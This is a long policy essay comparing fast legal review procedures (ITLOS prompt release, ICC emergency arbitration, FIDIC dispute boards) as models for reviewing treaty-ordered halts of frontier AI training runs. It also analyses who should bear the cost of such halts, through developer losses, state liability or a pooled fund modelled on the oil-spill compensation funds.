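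Prompt release applications take priority over all the tribunal's other work. According to ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews*, the hearing must begin within about 15 days, each side normally gets one day to speak, and the judgment follows within 14 days. The flag state can also authorise someone else, such as the shipowner's lawyers, to apply on its behalf. An AI treaty could similarly let a developer bring a case in its government's name, although the government could still refuse permission.

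The tribunal can work this quickly because it decides only whether the state must release the ship and how large the bond should be. The coastal state's courts still decide whether the crew broke the law.

The tribunal's first case concerned the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had detained. The first order ITLOS lists is dated 13 November 1997, and the judgment came the same year, so the case took at most seven weeks. But Guinea didn't release the ship until 80 days after the bond was posted. The tribunal later said that this was not prompt, but it found no breach because Guinea was not to blame for all of the delay. One judge mentioned translation problems and disagreement over how to carry out the judgment. A delay that long would last nearly as long as a whole training run, so a treaty would need to name the official who must let the chips restart and set a deadline for doing so.

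A bond works for ships because the coastal state wants the captain to appear in court and the owner to pay any fine, and money can secure both. In the *Juno Trader* case, the tribunal fixed the bond at €308,770.

A bond cannot replace a halt if the model itself is dangerous, but it could work well for a halt over late reports or an undeclared cluster. The developer would deposit an amount equal to the largest possible fine and resume training. A bond could also free the chips for other work while the suspect run stayed stopped, and the developer would lose the money if it secretly continued that run. For a leading company, the bond might have to be billions of dollars to outweigh the value of finishing first, and few start-ups could raise that much.

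The ship cases also show how a state can make a fast appeal pointless. In the *Tomimaru* case, a Russian court had confiscated a Japanese fishing vessel as a penalty, and the tribunal accepted that a genuine confiscation can end the right to prompt release. The equivalent for AI would be an order to delete the checkpoints. A treaty could forbid deletion until the review ended, if the developer kept the checkpoints in secure storage.

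### Emergency arbitrators

Many commercial contracts send disputes to arbitration, but setting up a tribunal can take weeks or months. An emergency arbitrator can order temporary measures in the meantime. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers arbitrations worldwide, introduced this procedure in 2012 and has received 287 applications since then (ICC, 2026). The orders are usually confidential, so outsiders know about their timing mostly from the rules.

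Under ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 1 June, the president of its arbitration court normally appoints the emergency arbitrator within two days. The arbitrator then has 15 days from receiving the file to issue an order with written reasons, unless the president extends the deadline. In the meantime, the arbitrator can order a party not to frustrate the application, even before that party knows the application exists, but must then hear the party's side immediately. Taylor and Lu warn in *ICC 2026 Rules* that national courts may not enforce these preliminary orders, though a party that ignores one risks consequences later in the case.

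The full tribunal can change or cancel the emergency order, does not have to accept any of the emergency arbitrator's findings, and decides any claims that arise from complying with the order. The emergency arbitrator may not sit on that tribunal, so the parties get a fresh assessment. The applicant must also file its main case within 10 days, unless the arbitrator allows longer, so it cannot stop at the emergency order.

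A developer could not use the ICC's emergency arbitrator procedure against a host state under an investment treaty, because the ICC rules exclude treaty cases from it. The procedure could be useful against a data-centre owner if their contract has an ICC clause. Suppose the owner wants to end the lease during a halt and wipe the storage for a new tenant. An emergency arbitrator could order the owner to keep the checkpoints for a few weeks, perhaps on condition that the developer puts up security for the rent.

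### Dispute boards on construction sites

On large building projects, a dispute board of independent experts often follows the work from the start. FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, includes such boards in its standard contracts. Mastrandrea (2024), in *DAABs Dos and Donts*, explains that the boards were meant to get contractors paid promptly by making quick decisions that bind both sides until arbitrators or a court overturn them.

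FIDIC's 2017 construction contract, the Red Book, requires the parties to appoint a dispute board when the project begins. The board's members visit the site regularly and can help informally with disagreements. They have 84 days to issue a reasoned decision on a dispute referred to them, according to Pinsent Masons' *How the FIDIC Red Book handles enforcing dispute adjudication board decisions*. Both sides must comply promptly, even if one plans to contest the decision. A dissatisfied party has 28 days to give notice, and arbitration can begin 28 days after the notice. If the board misses its deadline, either side can give the same notice and proceed to arbitration.

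A board on the Panama Canal expansion ruled on 31 December 2014 that the canal authority owed its contractors $233 million, as Cruces Trail's *Panama Canal Authority to fight arbitration award* (2015) reports. The dispute was over poor-quality basalt and the authority's slow approval of a concrete mix. According to FreightWaves' *Panama Canal Authority ordered to pay $234 million to consortium*, the contractors also got six more months to finish.

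The authority paid and went to arbitration. On 25 September 2020, it won an order for the return of $265 million, according to Reuters' *Panama Canal Authority Wins $265 Million Arbitration Case Against Expansion Project Contractor* (2020). LatinNews' *Panama Canal Authority wins arbitration case* puts the repayment at $240 million. The contractors tried to have the awards set aside, but a US appeals court upheld them, Atkin Chambers reports.

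The board's decision therefore stood for almost six years before arbitrators reversed it. The arrangement still worked, because the contractors had money to keep building and the authority could reclaim it afterwards. A provisional ruling that let a training run resume would be much harder to reverse, because the developer might finish and release the model before a second tribunal disagreed.

### The same deadlines applied to a training run

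The cost of leaving the cluster of 100,000 chips idle until a ruling would vary widely between these procedures. The figures below use the same rate of about $13 million a day and assume that each tribunal takes the full time its rules normally allow.

| Procedure | Days to a ruling | Value of the idle time | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic panel | 1 | $13 million | 1% |
| ICC emergency arbitrator | 17 | $222 million | 19% |
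| Prompt release of a ship, including the ten-day wait | About 40 | $523 million | 44% |
| Construction dispute board | 84 | $1.1 billion | 93% |

A dispute board decides quickly enough for a canal project that takes years, but it would be little better than an ordinary court for a training run.

In the faster procedures, the arbitrators or judges are already in place, or an institution can appoint one within two days without waiting for the parties to agree. They usually decide only part of the dispute, such as whether to release a ship. Most of the evidence also exists before the case begins, in an athlete's results, a ship's papers or a contract.

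A later tribunal can usually also correct a mistake, which makes it easier for the first one to decide on incomplete evidence. The Olympic panels are an exception, with awards that are final apart from limited recourse under Swiss law, since nobody can rerun an Olympic race two years later.

### Few independent experts, secret evidence and slow tests

A halt order would meet these conditions only partly. An AI treaty could appoint a panel in advance, but few people understand frontier training well, and many of them work for developers, advise governments or hope to do so. CAS bars its arbitrators from acting as counsel before the Olympic division. A similar rule for AI might have to cover consulting work, shares and recent jobs, and each exclusion would shrink the pool. One solution would be to put lawyers with no industry ties in charge and give them technical advisers who publicly disclose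 their interests.

A standing board for each large run would help more. Before anything went wrong, it could visit the data centre, read the test plan and learn how the developer measures dangerous abilities, as a dispute board does on a building project. Its members could then start work within hours of a halt. But a board that meets the same engineers every month may come to trust them too much, so its members would need to change from one run to the next.

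Some of the evidence may also be secret, for example because it comes from another company's tests or describes a dangerous technique. Under the Olympic rules, both sides are expected to produce everything at the hearing, which would be impossible here. Panel members could read the material in private, but they would need security clearance before the case began because clearance takes time. A cleared lawyer could challenge the material on the developer's behalf. Governments grant clearance, so a government could influence who sits on the panel by refusing it. The treaty would have to provide for enough cleared members from different countries that no single refusal could block a case.

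Testing is the hardest part to speed up. When OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused training in 2026, one pause lasted two weeks and the other several weeks. A panel that met three days after a halt would probably have only the result that caused the alarm and the developer's explanation of it. That is too little to responsibly decide whether the model was safe, but the panel could decide whether the halting body had enough evidence to stop the run while testing continued.

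### An illustrative timetable

The following timetable is an illustration that adapts the four procedures to a halt order. No treaty or draft contains it. The run stays stopped throughout unless the panel or the halting body lifts the order.

| Time after the order | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 6 hours | The halting body gives written reasons and the results behind them, and says exactly which run must stop. The developer saves a checkpoint. |
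| Within 3 days | Members of the standing board decide whether the evidence was adequate and whether a narrower order would do. |
| Day 14 | The order expires unless the halting body renews it, with a report on the tests so far. |
| Day 28 | The full board rules on the danger, using tests of the checkpoint. It can end the halt, set conditions for resuming or let the halting body renew the order. |
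| Every 14 days after that | The order expires again unless the halting body renews it for new written reasons. |
| After the halt | A separate tribunal decides any claim for damages. |

The first review would have a deadline of three days, whereas the NRC's rule for urgent shutdowns sets no fixed date. Three days is longer than the 12 hours the chemical weapons council has to block an abusive inspection. It should be enough time for reviewers to find a misread sensor or an order against the wrong cluster, and for the developer to argue that engineers could isolate the dangerous part of the run.

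Because the halt expires on day 14, the halting body must act to continue it. If the inspectors have stopped testing, as Ontario stopped most of its wind research, they will have nothing to report and the halt should end. To prevent a dangerous run from restarting because of a missed deadline, the halting body could prepare the renewal several days ahead, and the treaty could allow one emergency extension of 48 hours. The treaty would also have to treat a new order as a renewal if it is based on the same evidence. Otherwise, officials could let an order lapse and issue it again the next morning.

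The board's own delays need a different rule, because if the halt ended whenever the board was late, a developer could win by slowing the case down. The construction contracts let the parties go to the next stage when a deadline is missed, and the same rule would work here. A developer that had no answer after three days could go straight to the full board. The halt would remain in force, and the later tribunal could take the delay into account when it assessed damages.

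### Slower than the run, or faster than the tests

Suppose the halting body stops a 90-day run on day 45. If the first review ends the halt after three days, the run finishes on day 93 and the idle chips cost $39 million. If the order expires after 14 days, the run finishes on day 104 and the cost is $183 million. If the halt lasts until the full ruling after 28 days, the run finishes on day 118, almost a third later than planned, and the cost is $366 million. That would hurt any developer, but the model would probably still be worth finishing.

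If the review takes longer than the training run, the developer might win a ruling about a model it has already abandoned, as UPS won its case after FedEx had bought TNT. The halting body would also learn of its error too late to correct it in that case, and perhaps too late to avoid repeating it in the next few.

If a review finishes before the tests do, its result would depend mostly on who has to prove what. If the halting body had to prove danger by day three, it would often fail, and some dangerous runs would resume for lack of test results. If the developer had to prove safety by then, it would almost always lose, and the review would be a formality. This is why the first panel should decide only a modest question, and the question of danger should wait until day 28.

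Even so, the first ruling could influence the second. Experts who have publicly upheld a halt may be reluctant to admit three weeks later that the alarm was false. The ICC avoids this by keeping the emergency arbitrator off the full tribunal, while CAS normally keeps the same panel when a case is referred to the regular procedure. CAS's approach saves time because nobody has to learn the case again. Because so few people are qualified, an AI board might compromise by letting one member of the first panel sit on the five-member panel that makes the full ruling.

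Some tests will not be finished by day 28. The board could then rule on the results it had and require the halting body to list the remaining tests, with a date for each. The halting body would have a reason to choose tests that fit the schedule, even if slower ones would reveal more, so the board should be able to allow a longer test if the body can explain why it is necessary.

The timetable also depends on the length of the run. The later stages of training can be much shorter than three months, and a 28-day review of a two-week stage would again take longer than the stage itself. A treaty could shorten the deadlines for giving reasons and for the first review in such cases, but testing a model for dangerous abilities takes just as long after a short training stage.

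## Comparing the cases, and the arguments over who should pay

Most of the companies that authorities stopped could take their case to a court or tribunal, but the order usually stayed in force in the meantime, and very few recovered much of what they lost.

| Case | Who could challenge | In force meanwhile? | Time to a ruling | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US letter on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Anthropic, on narrow grounds; a customer sued | Yes | None; lifted after 18 days | Anthropic and its customers |
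| US supply-chain designations, 2026 | Anthropic | One suspended after 17 days, the other in force | 171 and 200 days | Anthropic, so far |
| US reactor shutdowns, 1979 | Owners | Yes | Orders ended after 72 to about 170 days | Probably electricity customers |
| German three-month shutdown, 2011 | Owners | Yes, in practice | Almost 23 months | Owners |
| German phase-out law, 2011 | Owners | Yes | More than 5 years | Owners, less €2.4 billion from the state |
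| Ontario wind moratorium, 2011 | Foreign investor | Yes | More than 5½ years | Windstream, less CAD 25 million from Canada |
| Quebec drilling ban, 2011 | Foreign investor | Yes | About 9 years from filing | Lone Pine |
| Hungarian power contract, 2008 | Foreign investor | Yes | More than 8 years from filing | Electrabel |
| Romanian tax benefits, 2005 | Foreign investors | Yes | About 8 years | The Miculas, while the EU blocks their $116 million award |
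| Seabed inquiry into NORI, 2026 | Contractor | Yes | 43 days, for a temporary order | NORI has claimed no damages |
| Schneider and Legrand, 2001 | Schneider | Yes | 10 months | Schneider, less €50,000 |
| UPS and TNT, 2013 | UPS | Yes | Almost 4 years | UPS |

The supply-chain designation that Anthropic challenged in California was the only order in the table that a court suspended while the case was pending. The shortest wait for a full judgment was 171 days. A developer with 100,000 idle chips would lose about $2.2 billion in that time. The quick results came from negotiation or temporary orders, so a developer that mainly wants to resume training should probably try those first.

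Companies that proved an order was unlawful seldom received compensation. RWE, Schneider and UPS all proved it, but received a total of €50,000 in damages. Most of the companies that did better had something specific from the state, such as Windstream's contract or the German production rights of 2002. Exceptions include Electrabel, which got nothing even though its plant had a 20-year contract, and the telecoms operator TDC NET, which won about $12 million in a Danish court.

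The table may exaggerate how badly companies do, because it omits cases where the government paid promptly and no court issued a judgment. It also omits companies that gave up without suing, which could bias it in the opposite direction.

### Four rules applied to ten halts

Suppose a halting body stops ten training runs for 30 days each, and each run uses 100,000 chips. The idle chips cost $392.4 million per halt, or $3.92 billion for all ten. One halt is wrongful and turns out to have been unnecessary. The other nine are lawful, but some prove to be mistaken.

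A treaty could leave the whole loss with the developers. It could make the halting body pay for the wrongful halt only, or for the mistaken halts as well. Or a pooled fund could pay a fixed $6.54 million, half the daily market rent of the chips, for each day of any halt.

| Rule | 2 of 10 halts unnecessary | 5 of 10 unnecessary | 8 of 10 unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers bear everything | Developers $3.92bn | Developers $3.92bn | Developers $3.92bn |
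| Halting body pays for wrongful halts | Developers $3.53bn, body $0.39bn | Developers $3.53bn, body $0.39bn | Developers $3.53bn, body $0.39bn |
| Halting body also pays for mistaken halts | Developers $3.14bn, body $0.78bn | Developers $1.96bn, body $1.96bn | Developers $0.78bn, body $3.14bn |
| Fund pays half the rent for any halt | Developers $1.96bn, fund $1.96bn | Developers $1.96bn, fund $1.96bn | Developers $1.96bn, fund $1.96bn |

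For nine of the ten developers, compensating only wrongful halts is no better than offering no compensation. The halting body pays the same amount however many false alarms it raises, as long as it follows the procedure.

If the body also pays for mistaken halts, the amount it owes depends on which mistakes developers can prove. In the middle column, four halts are mistaken. If developers could prove only two of them were, the body would pay $1.18 billion instead of $1.96 billion, and the other two developers would get nothing.

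The fund avoids this problem because nobody has to show that a halt was unnecessary, so it could pay within weeks. The drawback is that it would also pay developers whose models were dangerous. Excluding correct halts would cut its cost in the first column to $0.39 billion, but someone would again have to decide which halts were correct.

A fund that developers finance themselves would leave the industry's total loss unchanged. The ten developers would still lose $1.96 billion directly, and the industry would pay the other $1.96 billion through the levy. But a halted developer would lose about half as much at once, plus its share of the levy, and that difference could decide whether a start-up survives.

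### Would officials take more care?

An agency that pays nothing for a halt may treat the halt as free. Economists call this fiscal illusion. The usual remedy is compensation, which puts the cost in the agency's own accounts.

A halting body that weighed everything would stop a run when p × H > L, where p is the chance that the run would cause a disaster, H is the harm from that disaster, and L is the cost of the halt. If H is $100 billion and L is $392.4 million, the body should halt the run whenever p is above about 0.4%, or 1 in 255. Every halt at that threshold would be a sensible decision, even though 254 of every 255 would prove unnecessary.

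A long record of false alarms therefore wouldn't show that the body was careless. Having to compensate companies for mistaken halts could also make its decisions worse, because it would pay L for a false alarm but never H for a missed danger. If the inspector general was right about Davis-Besse, officials can hesitate even when the company bears the whole loss.

The case for payment is much stronger when the halt is wrongful. Holding a hearing or checking a sensor reading costs very little compared with $13 million a day, and a body that does these things can avoid paying compensation without becoming any slower to stop a dangerous run.

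Compensation could also make developers more willing to comply. They usually see worrying test results before anyone else, and a developer that expects to recover part of its loss has less reason to hide those results or move the checkpoint abroad. This may matter more than the effect on officials. To avoid discouraging voluntary pauses, a treaty could cover them on the same terms as ordered halts, provided the developer reported the problem promptly and inspectors confirmed that it was worth investigating.

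### Would developers take less care?

The standard economic objection to compensation comes from research on land. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) showed in *The Taking of Land* that if a government's decision to take land does not depend on how the owner uses it, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation is not. An owner who is sure of full compensation has no reason to avoid building an expensive house where a road is likely to go.

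If the owner's choices can influence the decision, neither full compensation nor no compensation is generally efficient. This applies to AI halts, since the halting body reacts to what the developer trains and how. A fully compensated developer might take too many risks. One with no prospect of compensation might rush to finish before anyone looked closely, or make its model so useful to the army that no government would dare to stop it.

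Even a small amount of compensation could change a developer's choice of training method. Suppose one method saves $100 million but raises the chance of a 30-day halt by 30 percentage points, because it makes the model's behaviour hard to inspect. The added risk has an expected cost of about $118 million, so a developer that bears its own losses would choose the safer method. If someone else paid more than about 15% of the loss, the opaque method would become cheaper for the developer. Compensating only mistaken halts would not remove this incentive, because many alarms about an opaque model would be false and the developer would be paid for the halts they caused.

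A fund could charge a higher levy to developers whose training runs are often halted, as car insurers charge more to drivers who often have accidents. It could also refuse to pay when poor records or missing tests had caused the alarm.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the original result about land. In Miceli's model, landowners authorise how much land the government may acquire, and the compensation rule does not affect how much they invest. Developers would have no such control over a halting body, so the objection from Blume and colleagues seems more relevant here.

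Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that a change in government policy is a business risk much like any other, and that markets usually handle such risks better than government relief does. On this view, a developer should treat a possible halt as it would a possible chip shortage, and choose its methods and contracts accordingly.

But Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, points out that Kaplow's argument concerns desirable rule changes. The argument fits a correct halt very well, and a mistaken halt reasonably well, since stopping the run was sensible on the evidence. It is a poor reason to refuse payment for a wrongful halt, because society gains nothing from developers planning for officials who break the law. Kaplow later complained that readers had often ignored the qualifications in the 1986 article, and partly blamed the article's exuberance.

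### Does the fear of damages deter regulation?

Critics of investment arbitration often argue that it causes regulatory chill, meaning that governments hold back from regulating because they fear having to pay. Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026), in *Investor‑state dispute settlement mechanisms*, a bulletin from the French central bank, warn that claims over cancelled fossil-fuel contracts may hinder climate policy. They say this is an added difficulty for emerging economies, which already need a great deal of finance for the energy transition.

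*Ending Investor State Dispute Settlement mechanisms* (2026) cites a UN expert's finding that fossil-fuel and mining companies have won more than $100 billion in awards. UNCTAD (2025) counts 1,401 known treaty cases by the end of 2024. These figures, the largest in the debate, show that claims are common and can be very expensive, but they don't measure how often the fear of a claim stops a government from acting, because each case concerns something a government did.

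*Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2023) provides more direct evidence, finding that host states had abandoned nearly 24% of the regulations that private investors disputed. Some of those rules may have been bad, or a new government may have dropped them for its own reasons, so the share abandoned out of fear could be well below 24%. But the figure also excludes rules that ministers never proposed. Much of the other research follows individual disputes, and it is hard to know how typical those are.

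Rao found that most claimants are small or medium-sized firms, not the giant corporations critics tend to picture, and that large firms are no more likely to win. A host state therefore couldn't assume that only the leading AI developers would sue.

*Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements* offers a reason to expect less chill in the gravest cases. In its economic model, chill occurs when the losses from having the wrong rule are intermediate, not when they are very high. A government convinced that a run could kill millions would stop it whatever the compensation bill, but it might hesitate over an AI model that could make fraud easier.

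Officials are rarely sure of the danger in the first hours of an alarm. A 1% chance of $50 billion in harm has an expected cost of $500 million, not much more than the $392.4 million for the idle chips. Doubt can therefore turn a possible catastrophe into an intermediate case, where fear of damages might change the decision. A halting body would also have a far smaller budget than most governments, so the prospect of paying damages could influence it more.

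The evidence supports some caution about making the body itself pay for mistaken halts. It is a much weaker argument against paying from a separate fund, since the officials who order the halt would not have to find the money.

### The undertaking in damages

English courts deal with the same problem in private disputes. A company may ask a judge to stop a competitor's conduct before trial, when nobody yet knows who is right. Since the first half of the 19th century, judges have normally required the applicant to give an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to pay for the competitor's loss if the order proves unjustified.

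The applicant gives the undertaking to the court, which decides later whether to enforce it. The applicant may have to pay even if it was not at fault, much as a halting body would under a rule covering mistaken halts. The court can refuse to enforce the undertaking if the other side behaved badly.

Public authorities are usually exempt from having to promise compensation for losses caused by an injunction they obtain. The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013). It began in December 2010, when the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, obtained an order freezing the assets of a company it suspected of selling shares illegally. The company had six accounts at Barclays. By an oversight, the order included a promise that the FSA would compensate outsiders, such as the bank, for losses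 the order caused them. The FSA asked the court to remove the promise, and Barclays objected.

All five Supreme Court judges sided with the FSA. They reasoned that a private claimant chooses to sue in its own interest and should risk its own money in doing so. The FSA, however, had a duty to enforce the law for the public, could spend only the resources assigned to it, and might fail to act if every order put those resources at risk. The judges acknowledged that innocent people could therefore suffer losses that nobody would compensate.

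The UK Supreme Court also rejected a common reason for not requiring the promise, that the authority's case looks strong. Earlier judges had sometimes accepted this reason, but the court observed that an authority almost certain to win has little to fear from promising to pay if it loses. The legal scholar Adrian Zuckerman, whose criticism the judgment discusses, had also argued that the promise encourages officials to take care before interfering with someone's liberty.

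A halting body would be in the FSA's position, so the same reasoning would protect it. But the FSA had agreed to pay outsiders' reasonable costs of complying with the order, such as a bank's cost of finding the frozen accounts, and the judges thought it sensible to treat such costs differently from open-ended losses. A halting body could do the same at modest expense. For example, it might pay for the data centre's engineers to isolate the halted run, but not promise to cover a month's lost rent.

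The exemption also has limits. In an older case about drug prices, Lord Wilberforce dissented because the court's order would let the state buy the drugs cheaply for the National Health Service until the case was decided, and so profit even if it lost. The same objection would apply to a government that gains when a foreign competitor stops training.

### Who would fill the fund?

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) have paid compensation for tanker spills for more than 45 years. The main fund, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Governments run it and the oil industry finances it.

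When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner pays first. The owner is liable without proof of fault, up to a limit based on the size of the ship, and must carry insurance (IOPC Funds, 2025). The international fund pays when the owner's payment does not cover the damage. An AI fund could copy this arrangement by having the developer bear the cost of, say, the first week of every halt, which would preserve some incentive to avoid setting off alarms.

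Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute. Governments report the tonnage, and the fund invoices the companies directly. It sets the rate by dividing the total it needs by the total tonnage (IOPC Funds, 2025). For its general fund in 2025, it needed £8 million and counted about 1.445 billion tonnes, so the rate was about 0.55 pence a tonne. A company that received 10 million tonnes would owe about £55,000.

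After a large spill, the members set up a separate claims fund and charge companies according to the oil they received in the year before the spill, so a company cannot avoid the charge by cutting its imports afterwards. Any surplus goes back to the contributors. For the *Nakhodka* spill of 1997, they paid £78 million and got £38.3 million back.

An AI fund could charge by the chip-hour. If contributors ran, for illustration, 10 million chips all year, they would use 87.6 billion chip-hours. Raising the $1.96 billion for ten halts would then require a charge of about 2.2 cents per chip-hour, or 0.4% of the $5.45 hourly rent. That looks affordable, but several features of AI would make the fund harder to run.

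The payouts would be large. IOPC Funds (2017) reported total payments of just over £770 million since 1978, which would cover the full idle cost of only two or three of the example halts. Contributions would also be concentrated among a few developers. A halted developer that used 30% of all the chip-hours would itself contribute about $59 million of the $196 million it received.

A pause on a whole class of runs would also bring all the claims at once. The oil funds pay at most about $1 billion per incident. With the same ceiling, an AI fund facing ten simultaneous halts could pay only 51% of what it had promised, or about a quarter of each developer's loss. The oil funds drew criticism for scaling down claims in this way before members agreed to raise the limit, according to the environmental news site edie.

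National shares could be contentious too. When the higher-limit oil fund made its first levy in 2006, Japan accounted for 31.64% of the oil. A temporary rule capped its companies' share at 20% and moved the difference to contributors elsewhere. American developers might well demand a similar cap. The United States is only an observer at the oil funds and China's membership covers only Hong Kong, which is not encouraging either.

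The cases also differ morally, because the oil industry pays fishermen and hotel owners who had no part in shipping the oil, whereas an AI levy would mostly move money between developers. The AI levy would therefore be closer to mutual insurance, which raises the question of why developers could not buy insurance themselves.

Kaplow (1992), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, would favour private insurance. In Kaplow's model, government relief is inefficient even when insurance makes policyholders somewhat careless, because relief shields people from the effects of their own choices. However, Masur and Nash (2010) conclude that private insurers cannot offer adequate cover against legal change because they cannot price it. Shavell (2024) notes that earlier writers found no such insurance on the market.

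Insurers would find AI halts especially hard to price at first, because they would have no record of past halts, the developer would know far more about its model than they did, and one order could trigger every policy on the same day. A few years of published halts and a fixed daily payment might make a small market possible, perhaps for halts longer than the fund covered.

States could pay instead. This is fairer in one respect, since the whole public benefits when a body stops a dangerous run. It would also give governments a reason to insist on good procedure, because they would have to pay for procedural errors. But voluntary contributions are unreliable, as the UN's fund for Haiti showed, and even compulsory ones would give the largest contributor a lot of influence over the halting body. A mixed arrangement seems more workable. Developers would pay for lawful halts through a levy,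 and states would pay for wrongful ones, because developers cannot prevent errors such as officials skipping a hearing.

### A false alarm from a rival state

A government could give the halting body false intelligence to slow a foreign competitor. It might inflict a $392.4 million loss and gain a month for its own companies, while losing almost nothing itself.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits a similar abuse of inspections by requiring the council's consent for challenge inspections and allowing at most 20 a year in any one country. It sets no maximum number of pause orders.

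Making the guilty state cover the developer's loss might not deter false reports, because secret intelligence is hard to check. If only one false report in five came to light, the state would expect to pay about $78 million per false report, which it might consider cheap. To deter it, the penalty would have to be several times the loss, and a powerful state might refuse to pay that.

The treaty could instead require an undertaking in damages from any state whose developers compete with the one it accuses. Such a state resembles a private claimant, since it stands to gain from the order. But the United States and China have both leading developers and the best intelligence, so the rule would apply to most of the useful warnings. An honest government with an uncertain but alarming report might keep quiet rather than risk having to pay damages.

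A limited undertaking would do less harm. The accusing state could promise to cover the costs of inspection in every case, but the developer's full loss only if the state had lied or been reckless. The fund could pay the developer at once and then seek repayment from the state, so that a start-up would not have to wait for two governments to settle their dispute.

The halting body could also remove much of the gain from a false report. If the report concerned a training method that the accusing state's developers also used, the body could pause their runs too until it had tested the method. This would add to the idle time, but a government would be more reluctant to raise an alarm that stopped its own companies. Pausing both sides' runs would not help if the report concerned something only the rival did, such as exceeding a computing limit.

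### Staff and customers

Much of the case against compensation depends on the recipient having been able to avoid the halt. A developer may have been able to, but a data centre technician or a contractor paid by the day could not, so compensating these workers would not encourage anyone to train a dangerous model.

It is hard to decide whose losses compensation should cover, because a halt could hurt the café near the data centre, the customer waiting for the model, and that customer's own clients, as well as the developer. English law gives no general right to compensation for lawful public action, even to someone who loses money because the police close a street. If a treaty covered every indirect loss, outsiders could easily be entitled to more than the developer.

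An international compensation scheme can handle large numbers of small claims. The IOPC Funds have settled 34,063 claims from the February 2023 spill caused by the tanker *Princess Empress*. For another spill, they helped set up a joint claims office and mobile centres to reach the people affected. The economic effects of a halted model would be harder to delimit, however, because they have no visible boundary like that of an oil slick.

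Protecting staff through the developer would be simpler. The fund could make its daily payment conditional on the developer continuing to pay the rent it owed on the data centre and its workers' wages, including those of contractors it had already booked. Workers would need to claim from the fund directly only if the developer went bankrupt.

Customers have a weaker claim when the model is unfinished, because they have not yet built anything on it and can agree in their contracts what happens if a halt delays delivery. Their claim is stronger when an order also withdraws a model already in use, as happened to Legion LegalTech in June 2026. In that case, the fund could distinguish between costs and losses by reimbursing the documented cost of moving to another model, up to a limit, but not lost profits.
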